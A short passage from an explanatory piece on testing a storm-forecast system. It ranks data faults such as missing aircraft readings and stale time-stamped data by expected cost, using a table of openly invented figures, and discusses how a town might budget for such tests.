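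To find those, the tester can try each fault on a few storms and multiply the fault's probability by the harm it adds. The figures here are again invented, with the harm of one needless evacuation as the unit.

| Fault | Chance per storm | Added cost when it occurs | Expected added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing aircraft readings | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Regional bias after a satellite change | 2% | 1.0 | 0.020 |
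| Old data under a new time stamp | 0.2% | 4.0 | 0.008 |
| Deliberate tampering | Unknown | Up to 9 | Unknown |

Missing aircraft readings come first, even though they do the least damage each time. The ranking depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and a few storms may not reveal a fault's worst effects. Tampering can't be ranked because nobody knows how likely it is. The town could set aside a fixed part of its budget for such faults and spend the rest in the table's order until the next test costs more than the losses it could prevent.
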